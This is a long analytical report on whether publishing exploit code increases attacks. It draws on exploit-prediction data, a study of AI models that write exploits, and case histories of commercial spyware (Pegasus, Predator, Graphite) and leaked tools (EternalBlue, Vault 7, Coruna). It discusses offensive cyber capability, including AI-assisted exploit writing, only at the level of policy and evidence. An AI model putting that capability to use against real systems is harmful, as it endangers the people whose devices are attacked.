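Allodi and Massacci concluded that public exploit code was a poor guide to real attacks, while Kenna and Cyentia concluded that it puts more organisations at risk. Both conclusions can be correct, because public code can multiply the odds and volume of attacks even though four out of five flaws with public code never show up in attacks.

Exploit kits are a better guide because their makers have reason to pick flaws that work reliably, give full control and affect common software. The makers then do the technical work and sell to people who nearly all intend harm. In the formula for harm, packaging raises the hostile share of users and their success rate. Publishing a proof of concept raises the number of users, but many are researchers and testers, and an attacker may still have to turn the demonstration into a working tool.

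Exploit code can also be packaged into tools after it is published. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute point out that both legitimate and malicious hacking tools incorporate published code, and that malware authors adapt it. This would explain why a minority of flaws with public code produce so much of the traffic. Once an automated tool includes an exploit, attackers can try it on every machine they can reach with almost no extra effort.

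The statistics support a limited claim about release modes. Published exploit code is associated with more attacks, especially mass attacks, but the flaws most likely to be attacked are those whose exploits criminals package and sell to one another.

### Does public code cause the attacks?

People don't choose at random which flaws to publish exploit code for. A ratio of eight could arise even if publication had no effect, because attackers and researchers may be drawn to the same flaws. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) reports public code for 4% of low-severity flaws and 14% of critical ones. If attackers also prefer severe flaws, severity explains some of the link between code and attacks.

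The software matters too. Volume 7 found only a loose relationship between public code and attacks across about 50 software makers. Adobe's flaws were by far the most likely to be attacked, while Drupal, which makes website software, had the largest share of flaws with public code. Volume 6, however, found that attackers had only a very weak tendency to prefer widely used products, so popularity probably does not explain the whole ratio. But the drop from almost four to one and a half in the 2013 samples suggests that the choice of software explains a good part of it.

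Attacks could also lead researchers to write exploit code, rather than the other way round. This probably happens, but for the 2019 flaws the first detected attack usually came last, after the patch and any public code.

Uneven detection is a harder problem. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) warns that its attack data come from sensors that look for known patterns and miss some attacks. Public code helps people write those patterns. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026), which turns proofs of concept into detection rules, examined 45 flaws in detail. For 33 of them, public Python code appeared before the first published detection rule, by a median of 22 days. Attacks that use public code are therefore easier to recognise than those that use private code, and will be overrepresented in the data.

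The tests in Volume 7 do not remove this problem, because they concern how soon a rule appears, and a flaw with no public code may never get a good rule. The sensors also record attempts rather than break-ins, and they count an attempt even if the target does not run the affected software. Automated scanning that harmed nobody may account for some of the factor of 15.

Record-keepers can also mistake the publication of an exploit for an attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, traced each date in their collection of 3,758 exploited flaws to its source and found that one of their data collectors had been logging the publication of an exploit as its use in an attack. This error had produced 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement. A study that relied on such uncorrected data would find a strong link between published code and attacks because it had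 counted the same event twice.

Another reason for caution is that the finding suited Kenna's business, since Kenna sold a product that ranks flaws by signs of danger, including public code. Cyentia carried out the analysis, but Kenna chose the topic and provided the data. Allodi and Massacci, who worked at a university, also found more attacks on flaws with public code, though the ratio was much smaller.

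These data sets contain little evidence about targeted attacks. Allodi and Massacci state that their results do not apply to such attacks, because a general antivirus product will rarely record an attack on one person or company. Spyware that a government uses against a few journalists would barely appear in any of these counts. The ratio of eight describes mass attacks on ordinary organisations, and we cannot use it to rank public exploits against secret ones by total harm.

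Publishing exploit code probably raises the odds of attack, but by less than a factor of eight. The effect on the volume of attacks has firmer support because free code plausibly makes large automated campaigns cheaper. Measuring either effect would require a sample of similar flaws whose code became public for reasons unrelated to attackers' interest, and none of these studies had one.

### Scores that predict attacks

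Security teams use public exploit code to predict attacks, whether or not it causes them. FIRST, an association of security teams, maintains the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days and is updated daily. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists public exploit code among EPSS's inputs, along with the software's maker, the flaw's age, its severity ratings and mentions of it online.

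The first version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, from 2019, estimated the probability that a flaw would be exploited within 12 months. Its developers suggested that users could check how much this probability would rise if somebody released a proof of concept. The increase would be a change in the forecast, not a measure of the effect of releasing the code. A model trained on data in which flaws with public code are attacked more often will raise its estimate when code appears, even if attackers would have exploited the flaw anyway.

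By its third version the system used 1,477 inputs. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) counts 24,133 flaws with published exploit code, of which 20,604 had code on Exploit-DB. GitHub, a general site for sharing software, had since become the main outlet. In 2022 it added 1,591 exploits, over five times as many as Exploit-DB and Metasploit (a widely used testing tool) combined. Repeating the 2013 method today with Exploit-DB alone would misclassify a great many flaws with public code as having none.

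FIRST does not share the model's data or code, so outsiders cannot check how much of a flaw's score is due to public exploit code. The system does not estimate damage or account for each organisation's defences. The 2019 developers said explicitly that they were scoring threat, not risk.

### Time from disclosure to attack

All the data on attacks discussed so far, except Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's, predate AI models that can write exploits. Attacks seem to have become much faster since those models appeared. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, measures the average time from a patch's release to the first attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average for 2018 as 63 days and reports that it has since turned negative. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks*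 gives the latest figure, from Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), as minus seven days, meaning that the first attack came a week before the patch on average.

The average time from patch to attack can be negative even if attackers don't turn public code into attacks within hours. Someone who attacks before a patch exists has usually not waited for public code either. If attackers use six flaws 20 days before the patch and four flaws 12 days after it, the average is minus 7.2 days. A larger share of zero-days would lower the average even if nobody became faster at copying published exploits. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy avoid such averages because these mix two different populations, and they report the positive and negative intervals separately.

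Other figures suggest acceleration. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, from the security company Rapid7, counts 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The median time before a flaw entered the list of known exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, fell from 8.5 days to 5. But a listing date shows when the agency acted, so the median would also fall if the agency learned of attacks sooner. For about two thirds of the flaws in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's collection, the recorded date of attack was the date of a catalogue listing. More than a thousand of the dates fell on days when somebody had added a large batch of old flaws.

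Estimates of how soon public code appears are no more stable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an earlier study of 3,164 flaws with public code, in which the median delay after disclosure was 2 days and the average was 91 days. In *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, the median was 12 days for serious flaws on CISA's list. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own data, the median was 610 days for exploited flaws whose code came out after disclosure. These studies cover different flaws and use different sources of code, so comparing their figures cannot show a trend.

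As in the older data, most flaws that attackers use have no public code that researchers can find. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found dated public code for 36% of their exploited flaws, compared with 31% in the 2013 lists and 35% in Kenna's. The 2026 figure cannot update the ratio of eight, because the collection contains only exploited flaws and calculating the ratio also requires data on flaws that attackers left alone.

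### What AI changes

AI could weaken the link between published exploit code and attacks by making it easier for attackers to write their own exploits. A published proof of concept helps attackers because writing an exploit takes skill and time. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026, can find a flaw in a program and produce a working exploit with little human help. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that this used to take a skilled researcher weeks. An attacker with such a model would have less need for other people's code and might need only the public description of a flaw.

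Mosk used the release of Mythos to test whether disclosing more flaws leads to more attacks. Anthropic's first partners included large US companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google, while its terms excluded Chinese and Russian companies. This gave Mosk a comparison group of companies that could not have joined, and the studies of exploit code had no such group. After the launch, the companies with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws as before, relative to the Chinese companies, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

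The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The share exploited within a month of disclosure, previously 1.4%, fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies. Some of that fall occurred simply because there were many more disclosures, so the unchanged number is more informative. Attackers apparently made little use of the extra information in the months that Mosk observed.

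The result does not contradict Kenna's, because the companies were publishing descriptions of flaws together with fixes, not exploit code. Anthropic chose the partners, so they were not a random sample, and Mosk could see whether companies had issued patches but not whether customers had installed them. The attackers had no access to Mythos, and the result might be different once they can use models of similar ability, through a hosted account or as open weights.

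If AI does make exploits easy for everyone to write, attacks on flaws without public code should become more common, and Kenna's 2.6% should rise towards its 20%. Publishing an exploit would then add less harm than it did in 2020, while publishing a description of a flaw would add more. Anyone with similar data could check this by repeating Kenna's comparison for flaws disclosed since 2025.

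## Case histories of commercial spyware

Most evidence on targeted spyware comes from case histories, because sensors that count mass attacks rarely detect a government hacking a few journalists. Commercial spyware is also the closest thing to a test of a closed tool with vetted buyers. Its makers keep the code private, say they sell only to governments and can cut off a customer. If strict control over release were enough to prevent misuse, there should be few cases of it.

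### How governments buy spyware

Governments that buy spyware pay mostly for a service. Phone makers keep repairing the flaws that spyware relies on, so a copy without updates would soon stop working. The vendor finds or buys new exploits, maintains the system and trains the customer's staff, while the customer chooses the targets. Contracts typically restrict use to cases of serious crime and terrorism, and often cap the number of phones a customer can monitor at once.

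A vendor can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, which the publisher of free exploit code cannot do. Several other people can also stop abuse.

| Stage | Who should stop abuse | Why the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Export | The vendor's home government, which licenses the sale | Officials also weigh diplomatic interests and don't see the targets |
| Sale | The vendor, which vets the buyer and sets the contract's limits | Refusing a buyer costs the vendor money |
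| Resale | Brokers and local resellers | Regulators may not know who they are |
| Use | The buyer's own courts and oversight bodies | The buyer may mislead them or invoke state secrecy |
| Servicing | The vendor, which can audit a customer or cut it off | The vendor may need the customer's cooperation to find out what happened |
| Discovery | Phone makers, app companies and researchers | They usually learn of an attack after it has happened |

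Israel's defence ministry licenses foreign sales by NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware. The United States has also had an informal say in such sales. Schneier's *Paragon Solutions Spyware* quotes a press report that Paragon, another Israeli vendor, asked which allied countries the United States would not object to as customers. The list reportedly had 35 countries, most of them in the European Union.

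Licensing works less well when officials cannot tell who is selling to whom. Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, is a "complex web of holding companies and vendors", according to *Markets matter* (2024), a study by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) identifies the secrecy around brokers and resellers as a gap in current policy. Other firms supply the vendors themselves, such as Discover-Tech, which helps them track and hack devices, according to *Exposing AdFection* by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The same investigation found that attackers had infected devices at the news network Al Jazeera with spyware from another vendor, Candiru.

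### Pegasus

Pegasus gives its operator access to the contents of a phone and can turn the phone into a recording device. NSO reported in 2021 that it had 60 customers in 40 countries, all of them intelligence agencies, police forces or militaries.

Some of the best evidence of what those customers did comes from WhatsApp, which sued NSO in California in October 2019, accusing it of trying to infect about 1,400 devices. According to Space War's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019), an AFP report, WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said the targets included more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists, or at least one in fourteen. The share of improper targets may have been higher, because WhatsApp could recognise only people whose work was publicly known, and Cathcart's two categories leave out opposition politicians and diplomats. But some of the other 1,300 may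 well have been the criminals and terrorists NSO says it designed the product to target.

The court ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton found the punitive damages excessive and cut them to about $4 million (Kovacs, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, 2025). The final judgment was $4,447,190 (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025). That is roughly $3,200 for each targeted device, and it goes to WhatsApp and Meta, not to the people whose phones NSO's customers attacked.

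Hamilton's permanent injunction, issued in October 2025, was a bigger threat to NSO because it bars the company from using WhatsApp to reach its targets. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*, NSO told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business". In December Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal.

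NSO is contesting liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). Eleven rights groups backed WhatsApp in Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). NSO was still filing arguments in August 2026 (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026), so the appeal court could overturn any part of the judgment.

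The injunction has been hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, citing a Meta engineer's discovery of 23 new accounts that showed signs Meta associates with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how the engineer found them because it feared helping spyware companies avoid detection. Hamilton ruled in October that the evidence was not "clear and convincing" and that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding detail (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar concern. A company that can detect spyware may therefore have to choose between winning in court and keeping its detection method secret.

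Pegasus was still in use in 2026. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concludes with high confidence that an operator used it that year to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protest movement. Investigators led by the SHARE Foundation found that attackers had targeted at least 14 people in Serbia with advanced spyware that year, including protesters, activists and opposition politicians. The attacks coincided with the run-up to local elections in March.

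### Predator

The Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis waited almost five years for a court to acknowledge that someone had spied on him with Predator spyware, as Rijtano (2026) reports in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*. It exposed his contacts, documents and messages, and let the operator switch on his camera and microphone. Greece's data protection authority identified 87 targets in the country.

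In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including the company's founder, Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israel's military intelligence service. The court sentenced them to up to eight years in prison but suspended the sentences pending appeal. Rijtano calls this the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. Nobody has identified the people who ordered the surveillance, even though a tool sold to a short list of governments should be easier to trace to its user than a published one.

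The US Treasury sanctioned Dilian and others connected with Intellexa in 2024, which froze any assets they held in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with them. But Charrier and colleagues describe Intellexa as a prolific buyer and user of zero-days that was still delivering "extremely capable spyware to high paying customers" in late 2025. Google sent its warning to several hundred targeted accounts around the same time.

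In December 2025 Amnesty International published leaked Intellexa material, including a training video in which staff connected remotely to customers' systems. Vendors often say they cannot see whom their customers target. The video undermines that defence for Intellexa, because staff who could look into a live system could have noticed a journalist on the target list. It does not establish that any of them did.

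The same month, the Treasury took three senior Intellexa figures off the sanctions list, but not Dilian. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) notes that one of the three was among those convicted in Greece two months later.

### Graphite

Paragon marketed its Graphite spyware as a more ethical product, but in January 2025 WhatsApp revealed that Paragon's customers had targeted about 90 of its users. Several journalists and human rights workers then came forward (Smalley 2026, *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*). Senator Gary Peters wrote in July 2026 that customers had targeted "over 90 journalists and members of civil society", but WhatsApp's count covers all the targeted users it found, and investigators have publicly identified only some of them.

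The best-documented cases are from Italy, where the intelligence services targeted Luca Casarini, Beppe Caccia and David Yambio, three activists who work on migrants' rights. The parliamentary committee that oversees the services found the surveillance lawful. The activists dispute the justifications for it and say the services seriously violated their rights.

The Citizen Lab and Italian prosecutors confirmed that operators had used Paragon's Graphite spyware against Italian journalists. Paragon said in June 2025 that it had ended its contract with Italy's intelligence agencies because the authorities declined its help in determining whether they had used Graphite against one journalist, according to Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). By Paragon's account, it enforced its rules, but it acted only after WhatsApp had exposed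 the attacks, and it could not establish the facts without the customer's cooperation. Its control over a licensed tool was therefore much weaker than the sales model implies.

Graphite has also had American buyers. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the Drug Enforcement Administration was using it, and The Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) covers Paragon's business in the United States. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. Within weeks, the Biden administration halted the contract to check whether it complied with a 2023 executive order that bars federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk or that foreign governments might misuse.

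ICE revived the contract in August 2025. By then a US private equity firm had bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice, a US security company. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that American ownership had let ICE get round the order without reducing the risk of misuse, since the spyware was the same.

ICE closed the contract in January 2026, but on 1 April its acting director told Congress that he had approved the use of a commercial spyware tool, which he did not name, against foreign terrorist groups and fentanyl traffickers. ICE's parent department said in May that it had no relationship with the company. Whether ICE ever used Graphite, or still has access to it through another supplier, remains unknown. Peters sent ICE eleven questions in a letter posted on the website of the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC, 2026), and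 complained that committee staff had been asking since December 2025 without getting a substantive answer.

The contract papers add little because ICE blacked out almost everything, according to 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*. One visible passage mentions "built-in guardrails", but these enforce Paragon's guidelines on operational security, which usually means keeping an operation from being discovered. They may have nothing to do with who is targeted. In August 2026 two members of Congress asked the government's audit office to review federal hacking (Starks, 2026, *Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans*).

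### What Google's zero-day count measures

Google's review of 2025 supports the idea that licensed sales spread powerful tools. Charrier and colleagues could attribute 42 of the year's 90 zero-days to a type of attacker. Of those 42, confirmed or likely surveillance vendors and their customers accounted for 18, state espionage groups for 15 and criminals seeking money for nine.

The vendors' first lead over the state groups was narrow. Google could not attribute the other 48 zero-days, and the state groups would have led if four of those had been theirs. The counting method also favours the vendors because they concentrate on phones and browsers, and several phone attacks that year needed three or more flaws, each counted separately. Undetected attacks bias the comparison in both directions, because state groups prefer poorly monitored devices at the edge of a network and vendors seem to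 have become better at hiding.

Vendors' customers are mostly governments, so most of the 33 zero-days in the first two groups probably served government surveillance or espionage. The groups differ mainly in whether a government used its own hackers or paid a supplier. Charrier and colleagues conclude that vendors are supplying zero-days to a wider range of customers than ever before. That fits the access-channel explanation, since a licence lets a government use exploits it could not have built.

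### Buyers and victims

No outsider has a complete list of spyware customers. Steven Feldstein and a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, counted 74 governments that bought spyware or phone-forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that at least 80 countries had bought commercial intrusion software over the previous decade. By April 2026 it estimated that about 100 countries had access to spyware and other intrusion tools, according to Michigan Public.

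These figures probably reflect real growth but can't measure it precisely. Carnegie's count includes tools that extract data from a phone already in police hands, and a country can have access to intrusion tools without buying them. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) gives another widely quoted figure, 435 entities in 42 countries, but it counts market participants such as vendors and investors, not how many governments buy spyware.

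Spyware reaches far fewer people than mass attacks do.

| Case | Recorded scale | Who the attackers hit |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 locked computers | Anyone without the patch, including hospitals |
| Cracked Cobalt Strike, over two years | About 1.5 million attempted infections | Whoever criminals could reach |
| Pegasus through WhatsApp, 2019 | About 1,400 targeted devices | Chosen people, including over 100 journalists and rights defenders |
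| Predator, Google's 2025 warning | Several hundred targeted accounts | Chosen people |
| Graphite through WhatsApp, 2025 | About 90 targeted users | Chosen people, including journalists and activists |

Each spyware figure comes from a single discovery, so the true totals are larger. A lawyer for NSO told a European Parliament inquiry in 2022 that Pegasus customers targeted 12,000 to 13,000 people a year. With 60 customers, that is a little over 200 people per customer. At that rate, Pegasus would take about 16 years to target as many people as the number of computers WannaCry infected in a few days.

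Unlike WannaCry's attackers, whose victims were strangers to them, a spyware operator chooses people because of what they know or whom they oppose. Krzysztof Brejza was running the campaign against Poland's ruling party when his phone was infected with Pegasus, in surveillance requested by the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau. Brejza, now a member of the European Parliament, told Rijtano that the operators took 85,000 messages covering ten years, and that national television broadcast altered versions to discredit him. If that is right, the infection exposed everyone who had written to him and may have influenced an election.

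### The defence of closed sales and the reply

Vendors and their customers have a reasonable case. Encrypted messaging has made ordinary wiretaps much less useful, and police may have no other way to read a trafficker's messages. Lawful operations also stay secret, so the public record contains the abuses and few of the successes. By selling to 60 agencies instead of to everyone, NSO has kept Pegasus away from most criminals, and nobody has used it for an attack on the scale of WannaCry. (Coruna and DarkSword, two iPhone exploit kits that surveillance customers used, also reached other attackers.)

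Vendors sometimes enforce their rules. NSO disclosed during the WhatsApp case that it had disconnected ten customers for abuse, and Paragon says it dropped Italy as a customer. Ten is a lot for a company with about 60 customers at a time, which suggests that NSO's enforcement is more than symbolic. But it also suggests that NSO's vetting had approved at least ten governments or agencies that later abused the product.

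The main objection to vetting is that it can exclude a criminal gang, but in the cases above the abuser was usually an approved customer. Poland's anti-corruption bureau and Italy's intelligence services were the kind of buyer that vetting is meant to approve. A vendor can check a government before the sale, but the government or its priorities may change afterwards.

The activists and the Italian state agree that the hacking took place, but disagree over who is entitled to decide whether it was misuse. A contract that forbids unlawful use won't protect Casarini if an Italian committee finds that spying on him was lawful. In Spain and Hungary, according to Rijtano, state secrecy prevents victims from learning who spied on them or why, so nobody outside the government can check whether the surveillance broke the contract.

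It is harder to know what would have happened without the vendors. A government with skilled hackers could have spied on its critics anyway, and others might have used informers or phone taps. But many customers probably could not have built anything like Pegasus, so the sales likely added a large marginal risk in those countries. It is not clear that publishing Pegasus would have been safer. Criminals would have had the tool, but Apple, Google and WhatsApp could have fixed the flaws it exploited much sooner. Keeping it closed limited the number of attackers but left their targets undefended for longer, and the delay mostly harmed people whom governments wanted to watch.

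### What sanctions, lawsuits and diplomacy have changed

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which makes it difficult for American companies to do business with NSO. The listing has hurt the company enough that it is fighting it. NSO has spent close to $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020, almost twice the WhatsApp judgment, and its main aim is thought to be getting off the list. In late 2025 it said that American investors had acquired it, and it appointed David Friedman, President Trump's former lawyer and ambassador, as chairman. The FBI had tested Pegasus in 2020 and 2021, and NSO told the appeal court that future American use was "reasonably foreseeable".

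US policy has since loosened. The main evidence is the Trump administration's decisions on Intellexa and on ICE's contract. Feldstein told Michigan Public that pressure on the industry peaked under President Biden and that "we're starting to see erosion". Vendors have a reason to wait out sanctions if the next president may withdraw them.

Lawsuits have revealed facts that export officials never published, such as the number of customers NSO disconnected. They may also make later cases easier. *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses*, by the US privacy group EPIC, argues that NSO can no longer claim that California is too inconvenient for a trial, since its witnesses have now testified there. Salvadoran journalists are also suing the company. But a suit takes years, and few victims have the money and detection skills that WhatsApp had.

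The European Parliament's spyware inquiry called in June 2023 for stronger safeguards, a fund for victims' legal costs and an independent laboratory to examine phones. Three years later, nobody had carried out the recommendations. Sophie in 't Veld, who wrote the inquiry's report, told Rijtano that governments now "feel safe, untouchable".

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and researchers together to address the spread of commercial hacking tools. It produced a code of practice for states in April 2025, and more than 20 governments signed up. They promised to control exports, to use such tools lawfully and under oversight, and to respond to irresponsible use. The code is voluntary and there is no penalty for breaking it. Israel was not among the first signatories. Critics can cite the code as an agreed standard, but there is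 little sign yet that any government has stopped an operation because of it.

The market has kept growing. Paragon and REDLattice had combined revenue of $267 million in the year to June 2026, up 29%, and plan to list on the Nasdaq around the end of the year. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Smalley that a listing would force Paragon to disclose more about its business and give shareholders some influence over the company. She also said the listing was a bad sign for anyone trying to limit the spread of spyware.

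## Case histories of closed tools that were leaked, stolen or resold

NSO and Paragon kept control of their code, so most of the known abuse of their tools came from approved customers. Thieves, insiders and resellers have passed on exploits that other companies and intelligence agencies meant to keep secret. These cases come closer to a test of how release mode affects misuse, because the tool stays much the same while more people get it.

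### Hacking Team, 2015

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. On 5 July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including source code, emails and working exploits for Adobe Flash, a program that web browsers used to play video and games.

Adobe had not known about the flaws. It fixed the first on 8 July and two more the following week. Before the first fix, and within about two days of the leak, the operators of several large exploit kits had added the first exploit. The security company Malwarebytes called this one of the fastest cases it had documented, and suggested that the detailed instructions in Hacking Team's files had helped. By 8 July two Chinese espionage groups were also using the exploit, according to another security company, FireEye. Trend Micro traced only limited use of it before the leak, in South Korea and Japan.

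The spyware spread much less than the exploits. F-Secure found a spying group using one component against people working on foreign and security policy, and in 2020 Kaspersky found another component in attacks on diplomats. The Flash exploits fitted straight into kits that criminals already rented out, whereas running the full spyware required servers, skill and a reason to spy on someone.

### EternalBlue, 2016 to 2017

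In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacking tools from the NSA and tried to sell them. Nobody has publicly established how it got them. According to the Washington Post, the NSA had used one of the tools, EternalBlue, for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw it exploited only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released its patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue online on 14 April. WannaCry followed on 12 May and NotPetya, a more destructive attack, on 27 June.

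At least one other group had some of the NSA's tools before the leak. In May 2019 Symantec reported that a group it calls Buckeye, one of the two Chinese groups that had used Hacking Team's Flash exploit, had been using a version of an NSA backdoor since March 2016. Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own exploit for a Windows flaw that related NSA tools also used. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely captured the NSA's tools while the agency was attacking a target, then rebuilt them. It considered theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by a rogue insider less likely.

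Before the Shadow Brokers' release, Buckeye's known targets were a few organisations in Hong Kong and Belgium. A foreign group had obtained the capability through theft or capture a year before anyone published it, but the known harm stayed small. Buckeye was a spying group with little reason to infect strangers, and Symantec could count only the attacks it saw.

Symantec found early versions of the WannaCry ransomware that did not use the leaked exploit EternalBlue. One infected more than 100 computers at a single organisation in February 2017, and another reached at least five organisations in late March. They were almost identical to the May version, except that the attackers relied on stolen passwords to spread them. The May version used EternalBlue to spread by itself and locked more than 200,000 computers. The ransomware and its makers were otherwise the same, so the leaked exploit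 probably caused most of the increase.

Cyence, a firm that modelled cyber risk for insurers, estimated that WannaCry cost about $4 billion, and other estimates ran to $8 billion. The British health department later estimated the cost to the NHS at £92 million, most of it for IT support after the attack. The usual figure for NotPetya is $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Andy Greenberg of Wired in 2018. Greenberg's figures for six of the worst-hit companies, including the drug maker Merck and the shipping company Maersk, add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the total is an estimate of other victims' losses. The White House did not publish its method.

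EternalBlue was also only partly responsible for NotPetya. The attackers, whom the United States and Britain identified as the Russian military, got in through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya then spread with stolen passwords as well as the NSA's exploits, so it could reach computers that had been patched against those exploits. A state with Russia's skills might have built something similar without the leak, although probably not as quickly.

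### Vault 7, 2017

On 7 March 2017, a week before Microsoft's patch, WikiLeaks began publishing files from the CIA's hacking unit under the name Vault 7. Most of the 8,761 documents and files in the first batch were internal pages describing tools, and WikiLeaks said it was holding back the working code. Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, had stolen the material. In 2024 a court sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes.

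Researchers have found far less reuse of the CIA's tools than of the NSA's or Hacking Team's. Cisco read the leaked CIA documents and found a serious flaw in 318 models of its network switches. It warned customers ten days after the leak, before it had a patch. In 2022 the Chinese company Qihoo 360 detected a backdoor adapted from Hive, a CIA program. Hive was an exception because WikiLeaks had published its source code.

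Capability does not explain the difference, since the CIA's tools also came from a well-funded agency, and Symantec linked them to pre-leak attacks on at least 40 targets in 16 countries. The form of the leak seems to have mattered more. As Shevlane and Dafoe's theory predicts, a description of a tool mainly helps people who could nearly have built it themselves, and such people are usually spies who try to avoid notice. The tools' purpose mattered too. Many needed physical access to a device or were for use after a break-in, so they offered little to a criminal who wanted to attack thousands of strangers.

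Some reuse may have gone unnoticed. A CIA review, which Senator Ron Wyden released in part in 2020, concluded that the agency might never have learned of the theft if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead of publishing it.

### Peter Williams and Trenchant, 2022 to 2025

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and selected allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components from its secure network and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. His contracts with the broker included payments for continuing support, much like a spyware vendor's contracts with its customers.

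Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 and was later sentenced to 87 months in prison, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*. Prosecutors put his earnings at $1.3 million and his employer's losses at $35 million. Details read out in court pointed to a broker called Operation Zero, which advertises for zero-days and lists the Russian government among its customers. The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero on the day of the sentencing.

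Uren (2025) adds in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that Williams led Trenchant's own investigation into a suspected leak. A researcher lost his job over it and told TechCrunch that he was a scapegoat. Williams had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, so vetting had not helped either.

Uren argues that governments should respond by improving personnel security rather than clamping down on private exploit firms. He seems right that there is demand for these firms' tools. The NSA will not share its best tools with the FBI because it fears the FBI would use them up on short-term cases, and smaller agencies can't build their own. His suggestion that secrets are arguably less likely to leak from intelligence agencies has less support, since the NSA and the CIA suffered two of the largest leaks on record.

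The harm from Williams's sales is unknown. A US attorney said the exploits were "likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims", but the Justice Department named no victims and did not identify the exploits. A private sale leaves far fewer traces than a public leak, so the lack of named victims is only weak evidence that there were few.

### Coruna, 2025

The Coruna kit contained 23 exploits, arranged in five sets that could each take over an iPhone. Together they covered iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked the kit through three users in one year.

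| When | Who used it | Whom they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor | Chosen targets |
| Summer 2025 | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users visiting compromised Ukrainian websites |
| End of 2025 | Criminals operating from China | Anyone who opened one of many fake finance websites on a vulnerable iPhone |

The Russian group's kit was identical to the first customer's. The criminals used the same exploits but then installed different software, which searched phones for bank details and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets and could steal from 18 wallet and finance apps. Google's analysts thought a language model might have written some of the comments in the criminals' code.

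The number of attackers hardly changed from one stage to the next, but their aims did, and their targets widened from a few people to the general public. eSecurity Planet's *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones* reports thousands of victims, though Google's account gives no total. One sale or theft that reached a criminal group was enough for this to happen without anyone publishing Coruna, which is strong evidence that the access channel can matter more than the official release mode.

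Coruna was already old when all this happened. Apple fixed the flaw in January 2024, 13 months before Google caught the first customer exploiting it, so even the targeted operation relied on a phone that had not been updated. By the end of 2025 criminals could reach only phones that were about two years behind on updates, but there were still enough of them to make the fake websites worth building.

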